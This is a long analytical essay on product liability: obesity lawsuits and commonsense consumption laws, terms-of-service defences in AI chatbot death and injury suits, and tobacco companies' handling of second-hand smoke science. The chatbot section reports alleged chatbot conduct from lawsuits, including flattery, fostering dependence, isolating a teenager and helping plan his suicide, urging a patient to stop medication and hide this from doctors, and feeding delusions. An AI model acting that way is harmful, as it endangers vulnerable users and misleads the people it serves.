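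In January 2005, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived part of the suit on procedural grounds in *Pelman v. McDonald's Corporation* (2005). One of the three judges was Guido Calabresi, whose writing on the cheapest way to avoid accidents supports holding sellers responsible, though another judge wrote the opinion. The court held that New York's law on deceptive practices does not require customers to prove they relied on a particular advertisement, and that questions about diet and exercise belong in discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. It did not reconsider Sweet's reasoning about choice, because the girls had not appealed on the negligence claims.

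Bloomberg reported that the ruling gave the teenagers more leverage in any settlement talks. Overlawyered's *McDonald's obesity suit back* (2005), a post on a blog critical of American litigation, objected to that leverage, arguing that if plaintiffs can demand documents before they have a convincing case, companies will settle weak suits to avoid the cost of defending them, and the payments will encourage more weak suits.

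The documents never reached a jury. In October 2010 a new judge, Donald Pogue, refused to let the teenagers represent other children. He explained in *Pelman v. McDonald's Corp* (2010) that each child would need a separate inquiry into what had caused the illness. Brown treats this as the end of the litigation, but Pogue also told the parties to submit a new schedule, so the girls' own claims were still pending at that point. One teenager's damages would hardly have paid for experts on her diet, exercise and family history.

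### What a commonsense consumption law does

Brown counts 26 states that passed commonsense consumption laws between 2003 and 2013. These laws, which critics and reporters often call cheeseburger bills, bar lawsuits that blame food sellers for obesity and related illness. The National Restaurant Association led the campaign for them, while the industry-funded Center for Consumer Freedom ridiculed the lawsuits in the press. Oklahoma's highest court struck down the state's law in 2013 for unrelated reasons, but the legislature enacted the same wording again in 2025.

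The House of Representatives passed a national version, the Personal Responsibility in Food Consumption Act, in 2004 and again in 2005, but the Senate did not.

Brown classes seventeen of the state laws as broad and nine as narrow. Missouri's broad law, for example, protects food companies from any claim under state law that arises from weight gain, obesity or a related health condition. Broad laws usually do not protect companies that knowingly and wilfully broke a state or federal rule. In Idaho, this means that the company intended to deceive or injure consumers or actually knew that it was injuring them. The narrow laws bar injury claims based on long-term eating but leave room for suits over deceptive marketing. Neither kind protects a restaurant that serves contaminated food.

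| Claim by a customer | New York (no such law) | Narrow law | Broad law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food was fattening and I became obese | Fails, because everyone knows | Barred | Barred |
| The food was addictive, nobody warned me, and I became obese | Possible, if specific | Barred | Barred |
| Advertisements misled me about the food and I became obese | Possible | Often possible | Only for a knowing and wilful violation |
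| The food was contaminated and poisoned me | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The second row shows that these laws go further than *Pelman*. Sweet's reasoning protected sellers from claims about dangers that customers know, but the statutes protect them from claims about obesity even when a hidden danger caused it. A negligence claim for weight gain would fail in all 26 states, even if it relied on the argument about processing that Sweet thought worth hearing. Colorado's legislature gave its reason in the statute, which describes obesity as one of the "long-term manifestations of poor choices".

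### Legislators or juries

Supporters rely first on personal responsibility. After the September 2003 ruling, Pizza Marketplace reported the restaurant association's statement that the suit was baseless and a Gallup poll in which 89% of Americans said restaurants should not be legally responsible for obesity-related health problems. McDonald's had responded to the first dismissal with a statement, published by QSR Magazine, that it had provided nutrition information for 30 years so that customers could make informed choices. The teenagers disputed how easy that information was to find, and McDonald's had promised New York's attorney general in 1987 that it would display it better.

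The second argument is that legislatures should decide what to do about obesity. Almost one in four American adults visited a fast-food restaurant on any given day, so a legal theory that worked for Pelman could have worked for millions of others, and juries would have reached inconsistent verdicts. A legislature can set one rule for every seller, as Congress did in 2010 when it required large restaurant chains to post calorie counts on their menus. The counts gave customers much of the information that the teenagers said they had lacked.

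That example helps the supporters, but a commonsense consumption law takes the question away from juries without requiring restaurants to change their food or menus. The poll also weakens the case for immunity, since jurors who share the majority's view would seldom find for an obese plaintiff. Overlawyered gave the stronger reason for the laws, which is the cost of defending a suit long before a jury hears it.

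Critics say the main thing plaintiffs lost was discovery. Smokers began to do better in court once internal documents revealed what cigarette companies knew, and Meta's own files helped Kaley G.M. At least ten of the food laws require a plaintiff who alleges a knowing violation to describe it in detail at the outset, and they halt discovery while the company's motion to dismiss is pending. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence of what the company knew before she can see the documents that might contain it.

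Nobody knows whether food companies have files like the tobacco industry's. It is a real possibility, because Philip Morris owned Kraft for years and the maker of Camel cigarettes belonged to the same group as Nabisco. But shared ownership doesn't prove that the food companies used the same methods, and much of what Sweet found surprising about McNuggets came from ingredient lists that McDonald's had published.

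Some critics would hold the companies liable even if they had hidden nothing. *Why Suing McDonald's Could Be A Good Thing* (Colb, 2003) argued that companies should bear the costs they inflict on others. Defenders of personal choice can reply that the customer takes part in the purchase, so the argument applies better to the taxpayers who pay for her treatment than to her.

The laws have also produced some evidence in favour of personal responsibility. *Do Cheeseburger Bills Work?* (Carpenter and Tello-Trillo, 2015) compared states before and after they passed one. Heavier people reported more attempts to lose weight and ate more fruit and vegetables after the laws passed, as supporters would predict if people take more care when they cannot sue. But few customers can have known their state's law on obesity suits, so the publicity about personal responsibility may explain the change better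 than the lost right to sue. The reported attempts also do not show that people lost weight.

### Ultra-processed food in court

Plaintiffs in the newest suits have revived the argument about processing, now using the term "ultra-processed". Nutrition researchers apply it to industrial products, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and chicken nuggets, that are made largely from refined ingredients and additives not found in home kitchens. In December 2024 a young man named Martinez, who had developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease, sued Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and other large food companies in Pennsylvania. He alleged that they had used the tobacco industry's techniques to make addictive food and had marketed it to children.

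Pennsylvania has no commonsense consumption law, so a court could consider the claim. The first judge called the complaint "woefully deficient" and dismissed it in August 2025. Martinez added details about what he had eaten, but another judge dismissed the case permanently in 2026, according to *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive* (Zimmerman, 2026). The court ruled against him on causation, not because he had chosen to eat the food. It held that he could not show that the companies' products had caused his diseases, and that childhood illness rising along with sales of ultra-processed food did not prove it.

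Pelman's second complaint and her attempt to represent other children both failed on causation, which is harder for eaters to prove than for smokers. A civil plaintiff must show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. If smokers get lung cancer seven times as often as non-smokers, six of every seven smokers with the disease would not have had it without cigarettes, a probability of 86%. Suppose that a diet heavy in ultra-processed food raises the risk of diabetes by half. Two of every three people on that diet who get diabetes would have got it anyway, so the probability that the food caused any one person's illness is only 33%, and all three would lose even though it harmed one of them.

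A city that sues food makers does not have to identify which people their products made ill. San Francisco sued several major food makers in December 2025, seeking the cost of treating illness that it attributes to ultra-processed food. It accuses them of unfair and deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with the health or comfort of a whole community. If the food caused a third of heavy eaters' diabetes, the city could claim a third of the cost of treating it. The companies also cannot argue that the city chose to eat the food, just as cigarette makers could not argue that the states had chosen to smoke.

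The companies can still argue that the city's costs come from its residents' choices. Courts also disagree about whether nuisance law covers ordinary products. A California appeals court applied it to former makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it in an opioid case in 2021. San Francisco's case returned to a California state court in April 2026, and no judge or jury has decided whether the city's accusations are true.

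### Is food addictive?

Brown argues that the statutes are scientifically out of date, because legislators treated overeating as a choice before most people had heard of food addiction. The evidence on food addiction is more divided than Brown suggests. Brown's most vivid example is an experiment by Magalie Lenoir and colleagues (2007), in which most rats preferred sweetened water to cocaine. But the experiment relied mainly on saccharin, which contains neither sugar nor calories. It shows that rats find sweetness very attractive, but it is little evidence of whether people lose control over eating hamburgers.

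Researchers usually measure food addiction with the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that adapts the symptoms of drug dependence, such as craving and failed attempts to cut down. Pursey, Stanwell and colleagues (2014) pooled studies that used it and found that about 25% of overweight or obese people met the threshold, compared with 11% of people of healthy weight. If the scale is right, many people struggle to control their eating. But about three-quarters of the heavier group did not meet the threshold, so addiction cannot explain obesity in general, and a plaintiff would have to show that she was in the minority who did.

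Brain studies have not settled whether food can be addictive. Food and drugs both act on the brain's reward system, but so do other pleasures. Darcey, Hall and colleagues (2025) gave 50 adults a milkshake high in fat and sugar and scanned their brains for the surge of dopamine that addictive drugs typically cause. On average they found no significant change in dopamine, though individuals varied a great deal. Scientists also disagree about what the addictive substance would be, since food has no obvious equivalent of nicotine. Some prefer the term "eating addiction", which treats the problem as a behaviour, like compulsive gambling. The distinction matters in court because it is easier to hold a company responsible for an ingredient it added than for a customer's eating habits.

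The claim about processing has better support. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) housed 20 adults in a research hospital and gave each two weeks of ultra-processed meals and two weeks of minimally processed ones, in random order. The meals offered on the two diets matched in calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained about 0.9 kg, and they lost about as much on the other diet. They did not rate the ultra-processed meals as more pleasant.

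The trial was small and short, and it does not show that any one product caused anyone's diabetes. But it identifies a danger that ordinary customers probably do not know about. They know that fries are fattening, but few would guess that they will eat hundreds more calories from one meal than from another with the same nutrients on the label. This is much closer to the hidden danger that Sweet said could defeat the company's defence, and plaintiffs would not have to prove addiction.

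A larger version of Hall's trial could test how much the missing knowledge matters by telling a random half of the participants, before they ate, how much more people tend to eat on the ultra-processed diet. If the informed half ate less, the others had been making a poorly informed choice, and a warning on the packet would help. If both halves ate the same amount, a warning would do little, and the remaining question would be whether the companies could have made the food differently at a reasonable cost. In the 26 states with commonsense consumption laws, a customer could seldom get a court to decide that question in a lawsuit over obesity.

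## Terms of service as a defence when AI chatbots cause harm

State legislatures protected restaurants by passing commonsense consumption laws. Companies that run AI chatbots have no equivalent laws, but they have a contract with almost every customer. When a user or a bereaved family sues, the company can cite the terms of service that the user accepted.

### What accepting terms can do

Four kinds of clause matter after an injury. A warning, such as a notice that answers may be wrong, is evidence that the user knew of a danger. In a waiver, the user gives up the right to sue or accepts a cap on what the company must pay. Only the waiver is express assumption of risk. An arbitration clause sends the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury, but does not determine who was responsible. A ban on certain uses lets the company argue that the user misused the product.

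OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has all four in its consumer terms, which cap its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. Suppose a user who paid $20 a month dies, the family's loss is $1,000,000, and a California jury, applying pure comparative fault, would put 20% of the blame on the user.

| Clause | What the company argues | What the family collects if the argument succeeds |
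|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user knew the risk | $800,000 |
| Banned use | The user misused the product | $800,000, or nothing if nobody could have foreseen the misuse and it was the only cause |
| Full waiver | The user gave up the claim | $0 |
| Liability cap | The user agreed to a maximum | $240 |
| Arbitration | A court is the wrong place | Whatever the arbitrator awards |

American courts usually enforce online terms, even if the user never read them, when the company displayed them clearly and the user unmistakably accepted them, for example by clicking a button. Courts often refuse to enforce them if the only notice was a link that few people would see.

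Courts are much more suspicious of waivers for personal injury. California judges releases by nearly the same six factors that the Washington court applied to Peter Boyce's scuba class. Two of those factors favour a chatbot user more than they favoured Boyce, because she cannot bargain with the company or pay a little more to keep her right to sue. But courts also consider whether the service is a necessity, and few people need a chatbot the way they need a hospital. California also refuses to enforce contracts that excuse fraud or wilful injury, and its highest court held in 2007 that a release generally cannot cover future gross negligence.

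Under the third *Restatement*, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat a claim for personal injury from a defective new product. A waiver is therefore more likely to succeed if courts treat a chatbot as a service rather than a product. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service, and that nobody yet knows whether they will extend strict liability to chatbots.

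Arbitration clauses are easier to enforce, because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to treat them like other contracts. Their main weakness is that they may not bind the family of a user who dies. California courts generally treat a wrongful death claim as the relatives' own, so the relatives do not have to arbitrate it if only the dead person accepted the clause. A valid release of liability can still defeat their claim, because it removes the company's duty to the person who signed it.

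A warning can help a defendant even if it is not part of a contract, because its value depends on what it told the user. It can also matter in a suit by someone else. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the answer was false, and that its terms alerted users that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" (Ballard Spahr, 2024). A Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because of such warnings. Walters had not accepted the terms, but defamation depends on what the reader believes, and the journalist had been warned. A warning to the user does not help the company in this way when someone else is physically injured.

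### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known test of these clauses is a suit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about his mental health. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), his parents say the chatbot systematically isolated him from the people close to him, discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts, and helped him plan his death.

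According to Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. If the last figure is right, the company had a record of the danger while the danger was growing.

In its answer on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That is compatible with the parents' count, since a message recommending a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, but neither number shows what effect the other messages had.

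OpenAI then argued in the alternative, as cigarette companies did, that if anything about ChatGPT had contributed to Adam's death, the cause was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong* reports two of the rules the company cited, on age and on using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* adds a ban on bypassing safety measures, and advice on the company's website not to rely on answers without checking them. OpenAI also cited limited liability, according to the headline of Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

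The age clause is a weak defence. It required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but a boy that young could not bind himself to the terms, since minors can generally cancel their contracts. OpenAI also gave parents little help in enforcing the clause. The company's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) dates its parental controls to September 2025, five months after Adam died.

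A different problem with the self-harm clause is that the people most likely to break it are those who most need protection. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect after Adam's death, forbid the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm. That wording fits someone who encourages others better than someone who confides his own despair. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports OpenAI data indicating that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people. A use this common is foreseeable, though OpenAI could still argue that it foresaw the danger and responded by referring users to help.

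The clause on bypassing safeguards is OpenAI's best argument, because someone who deliberately defeats a safety device usually bears some blame for what follows. The argument is weaker if the device was easy to defeat. Adam's parents say he got round the warnings easily, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, so a user may lose that protection without trying to. A jury would also judge Adam as a 16-year-old in distress.

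The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer disturbing and accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He said the company had rushed out GPT-4o, the model Adam used, without full testing. He also said it had twice changed its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models' behaviour, to require ChatGPT to take part in discussions of self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI replied that the family had quoted selected portions of the chats. It filed the transcripts under seal, so nobody outside the case can tell which side is describing them fairly until a jury sees them in full.

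No court has ruled on the terms of service that OpenAI cited against Adam, and a ruling may take some time. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others, which OpenAI supported and the family opposed. His ruling, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), also halted arguments over whether the claims were legally sufficient until a coordinating judge took over. The coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December 2026, the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

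### Garcia and the arbitration clauses

In an earlier, similar suit, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024. The company makes Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after forming an attachment to one of the characters. The company's main defences were that the US constitution protects chatbot output as speech and that the app is not a product.

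Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that she treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Conway also allowed Garcia to sue over not being warned herself, because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. On this theory, Sewell's agreement to the terms of service is irrelevant, because his mother was the one who needed the warning.

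Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. She said only that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's outputs were speech, but Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suit, described the ruling as a finding that they are not protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, before any court tested Garcia's evidence.

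In another Character.AI case, a Texas mother testified anonymously to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had forced her into arbitration because of terms her son accepted at 15, and had pointed to a $100 limit on liability. Character.AI disputed her account and said it had never claimed that the limit applied to her. Arbitration is usually private, so even if a family wins, others may not be able to use the ruling.

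In September 2026 Microsoft lost an attempt to use OpenAI's arbitration clause against ChatGPT subscribers, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. But the subscribers' claims were about competition, and Microsoft was invoking another company's clause, so the decision is weak evidence of how a court would treat an injury suit against OpenAI. Public opinion may limit companies' use of these clauses more than judges do. In 2024 Disney tried to force a widower to arbitrate his suit over his wife's death after a restaurant meal, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service, but dropped the attempt after an outcry.

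### What users could have known about flattery

If a court refuses to enforce a waiver, the company can still argue that the user knew the risk. Most people have heard that chatbots make mistakes, and OpenAI's terms include this warning. But the families complain less about wrong facts than about a system that agreed with users, imitated affection and encouraged dependence. The petition to group the California cases lists the features they blame, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened flattery and constant availability.

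The Texas Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Grinnell*, holding that people in 1952 knew that smoking was unhealthy but not that it was addictive. Someone who expects a chatbot to get dates wrong has accepted a much smaller danger than someone who expects it to endorse a delusion. The latter danger was also not widely publicised when Adam Raine was using ChatGPT. In late April 2025, about two weeks after he died, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering. One of its developers later called the model "insufficiently aligned", The Decoder reported.

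Unlike earlier users, an adult who opened an account in late 2026 could hardly claim never to have heard of the problem, because newspapers have covered it heavily. But that general knowledge may not protect her for long. After months of praise and apparent sympathy, a user who starts out sceptical may come to trust the chatbot more than the people who warned her about it. A person who develops a delusion also begins to lose the ability to apply what she knows. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that several months of manipulation by ChatGPT led them into psychosis. If that is true, their consent, though valid at first, had become worthless by the end. The article also covers a suit for Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly drew him, unprompted,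 into bleak philosophical conversations.

The personal-choice argument is stronger in a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents say GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication without a doctor's approval. Wan had lived with epilepsy since she was 14 and presumably knew that a chatbot was not a doctor, so a jury could reasonably assign her some of the fault. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents also allege the chatbot advised her to hide the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test. A general warning to consult a professional is a weak defence if the product then advises a particular user against doing so.

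Wan's parents base an unusual design argument on OpenAI's Model Spec, which bars users from overriding the rule against reproducing copyrighted text but gives lower authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. They argue that since OpenAI could build a firm limit to protect publishers, it could have built one to protect patients. If so, OpenAI could have avoided the danger more easily than Wan could. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died.

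The eight US states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 had not accepted its terms of service. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, including that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". The states also cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was building dependence. The company's terms could help the states, since a seller that advertises reliability and disclaims it in its terms has given customers conflicting accounts of the product.

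OpenAI could test how much a better warning would help by telling a random half of new users, in plain words and at intervals, that the chatbot tends to agree with them. It could then compare how often each half asks someone else before acting on serious advice. If the warned users asked more often, the existing terms omitted something that mattered to people's decisions. If they did not, a warning would be a poor defence, because knowing about the danger would not have helped users avoid it.

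### People who accepted nothing

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reports that her heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. His estate sued separately in federal court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss that case in favour of the one in state court because the claims were not sufficiently parallel.

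The two suits arise from the same conversations, but terms of service can matter in only one. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg accepted its warnings and broke its rules. His mother, Adams, was not a user, so nothing he agreed to counts as her consent.

Soelberg's conduct can still reduce what Adams's heirs receive, because jurors can divide fault among everyone who caused her death. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as loss of companionship, but the family can collect all of the economic loss from any one defendant. Suppose the family's loss is $1,000,000, of which $600,000 is non-economic, and a jury puts 80% of the fault on Soelberg and 20% on OpenAI. OpenAI would owe all $400,000 of the economic loss and $120,000 of the non-economic loss, for a total of $520,000. If Adams had been the user and 80% at fault herself, OpenAI would owe 20% of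 the whole loss, or $200,000.

OpenAI cannot plead consent against such families, so it has to deny that it owed them any duty. Vandana Joshi's husband was one of two people killed by a gunman at Florida State University in April 2025. She alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the accused man's delusions and supplied information he used to plan the shooting. She also accused OpenAI of negligent entrustment, which makes a person liable for handing something dangerous, such as a car, to somebody unfit to use it.

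OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the suits over the shooting. Curley (2026) reports that in one suit the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. According to Field (2026), it argued in three of the suits that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The argument about factual information is strong where ChatGPT repeated facts available in any library. It is weaker against the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, because a book cannot encourage a particular reader in reply to what he says.

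The defence that the company could not have known also depends on the facts of each case. Families of people killed in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, say OpenAI's safety team wanted to report the gunman's account to the authorities but public relations officials overruled it. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies their claims about its internal decisions. If the families are right, the company had the warning it says it lacked in Florida. Its terms could even count against it, because a company that reserves the right to monitor conversations and close accounts would find it hard to say that it had no means of acting.

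### Laws on waivers and the rulings still missing

Some legislatures have limited companies' ability to use terms of service to avoid liability. A European Union directive on defective products treats software as a product and prevents companies from excluding or limiting their liability to injured people by contract. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. British law has long prevented businesses from using consumer terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would apply product liability to AI systems and stop companies from using contracts to avoid it.

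Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including causation and comparative fault, so OpenAI can still blame a user's conduct. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. The disclosure will inform some parents, but companies could also cite it in their own defence, as cigarette makers did with the warning labels the law required.

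No American appeals court has decided whether a chatbot is a product, and the answer largely determines whether a waiver could work. Trial courts have disagreed. Conway treated parts of Character.AI as a product, while the Los Angeles judge in the social media cases held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed. No court has decided whether a suicidal user's breach of a rule against self-harm counts as misuse, whether OpenAI's liability cap binds a dead user's family, or whether a warning about errors covers flattery. The coordinated California cases raise most of these questions. If those cases settle, as Garcia's did, the terms will continue to influence families deciding whether to sue, although no judge will have ruled them enforceable.

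## Second-hand smoke and risks to people who did not choose them

Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, so nobody could say that she had accepted its risks. Cigarette companies faced the same problem with far more people in the 1970s, when Americans began to suspect that second-hand smoke was harmful. The companies' best argument, that smokers had chosen the danger, did not apply to people who had never smoked.

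### The 1978 poll

Restrictions began before anyone had good evidence that second-hand smoke was harmful. In 1973 Arizona became the first American state to restrict smoking in public places for the sake of non-smokers, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, required them to offer non-smoking seats. Polls found that 60% of air travellers disliked sitting near smokers, according to the notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*.

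In a 1978 survey for the Tobacco Institute, the Roper Organization, a polling company, found that nearly six in ten Americans thought smoking endangered non-smokers' health. Nearly half of smokers agreed. Roper called this "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry" so far. Its pollsters reasoned that the industry had survived warning labels and the loss of television advertising because many people thought that what a smoker did to himself was his own business, but that what he did to others was a different matter. They advised the industry to find and publicise credible medical evidence that other people's smoke was harmless.

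At the time, the science did not clearly contradict the industry. As late as 1979, the surgeon general's report said that healthy non-smokers had little or no physical reaction to smoke in the air.

### Hirayama's study of wives

Takeshi Hirayama, an epidemiologist at Japan's National Cancer Centre, supplied the first widely noticed evidence of harm. *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* (Hirayama, 1981) reported on 91,540 married non-smoking women aged 40 and over. In late 1965, interviewers had questioned nearly everyone of that age in 29 Japanese districts, asking husbands and wives separately about their habits. Hirayama then used death certificates to find out who died of lung cancer over the next 14 years.

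| Husband's smoking | Wives | Wives' deaths from lung cancer | Deaths per 100,000 a year, adjusted | Risk compared with first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never or occasionally | 21,895 | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Formerly, or 1 to 19 a day | 44,184 | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more a day | 25,146 | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

If the husbands' smoke explains the whole difference, it caused about 60 of the 174 deaths. Hirayama found no significantly higher risk among wives of heavy drinkers, so a generally unhealthy household was an unlikely explanation. City air was also unlikely, because the pattern was even stronger in farming families.

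The added danger to any one wife was small. Heavy smokers' wives had an extra 9.4 deaths per 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 760 over the 14 years. Later researchers have found a weaker effect than Hirayama did. The British epidemiologists Julian Peto and Richard Doll judged in *Passive smoking* that the published studies were consistent with a 20% to 50% increase in risk. Akiba and Kinjo (2020), in *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, cite a pooled estimate of a 28% increase for Japan. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, compared the lung cancer risk to that of smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day.

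By 1986 researchers had completed 13 studies of second-hand smoke, and that year the US surgeon general devoted a report to it. He concluded that involuntary smoking causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. A National Academy of Sciences report published within weeks of his reached the same conclusion.

### Disputed science

The tobacco industry had already attacked Hirayama's work. In *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*, Ong and Glantz describe a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign that reached an estimated 80% of Americans. The campaign was based on a critique that the industry had commissioned from the statistician Nathan Mantel. According to an internal memo of July 1981, the industry's own scientists said that Hirayama was correct and that the Tobacco Institute knew it. An Australian court later ruled that a similar advertisement was false and misleading.

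About ten years after Hirayama's paper, the tobacco companies set out to produce their own Japanese study. Hong and Bero traced its history through internal documents in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*. Philip Morris provided most of the money, and one of its scientists discussed paying through an industry-funded research centre to "hide" the companies' involvement. Two Japanese professors were to lead the work in name, while the chief scientist of British American Tobacco directed it "behind the scenes". The paper was eventually published under the name of Peter Lee, an industry consultant. It disclosed the companies' funding but not who had directed the research.

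The paper's main argument was that some wives who claimed never to have smoked were lying, and urine tests of 400 women supported this. Peto and Doll had raised the same concern, reasonably, because smokers tend to marry smokers. But a great many wives would have had to lie to explain Hirayama's result. He put smokers' own risk at about 3.8 times that of non-smokers. For hidden smoking alone to double the risk among heavy smokers' wives, about 39% of them would have had to smoke secretly, while none of the non-smokers' wives did. To explain a 28% increase, 10% would be enough, so the objection is much stronger against the smaller later estimates. Allan Hackshaw and colleagues addressed it in 1997 by pooling 37 studies. They found a 24% increase in risk for people living with a smoker, and 26% after correcting for hidden smokers, diet and smoke that the comparison group had breathed elsewhere.

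According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, Judge Kessler later found in the racketeering case that the tobacco companies had publicly denied a danger to non-smokers that they acknowledged internally.

### Courtesy and the smoke-free laws

The companies also presented smoke as a matter of manners. An industry research summary, *SOSAS RESEARCH IDENTIFIED THE FOLLOWING SIX ISSUE AREAS* (1978), lists "annoyance/courtesy" as a separate issue from passive smoking. In the 1990s Philip Morris promoted "accommodation", under which restaurants would seat smokers and non-smokers apart.

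Courtesy can make exposure to second-hand smoke a matter of consent only if non-smokers who mind can ask, and smokers are considerate enough to stop. That may work between two strangers on a train, but not for a waitress who would have to ask every table, or for a small child at home. Courtesy also depends on non-smokers noticing the harm, and lung cancer, unlike a bad smell, takes decades to appear.

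Bans on smoking spread from aircraft and offices to restaurants and bars. In 1994 federal safety officials proposed rules for smoke in American workplaces, and R.J. Reynolds responded with a study of exposure in 16 cities. It reported that people breathed two to four times as much smoke at home as at work. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* found that most of the "smoking workplaces" in the data already restricted smoking, so the comparison understated workers' exposure where smoking was unrestricted. The officials dropped the proposal in 2001, but states and cities passed their own laws. In 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs. Akiba and Kinjo credit Hirayama's paper and the research that followed it with leading to Article 8 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect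 people from smoke in workplaces, public transport and indoor public places.

These laws do not cover smoking at home, where the women Hirayama studied breathed the smoke. R.J. Reynolds had a point about where exposure was heaviest, but used it to oppose protecting anyone at work.

Critics also suspected the laws' supporters of using non-smokers as a pretext. Reason's *Smoke and Mirrors* argued that the anti-smoking movement drew its strength from portraying smoking as a threat to everyone. The suspicion has some basis, since Ong and Glantz welcome the laws partly because they make it easier for smokers to stop. But the laws are no less justified for also helping smokers if protecting non-smokers would be reason enough for them. It probably would be, because bar workers cannot avoid the smoke during a shift, whereas smokers can usually step outside.

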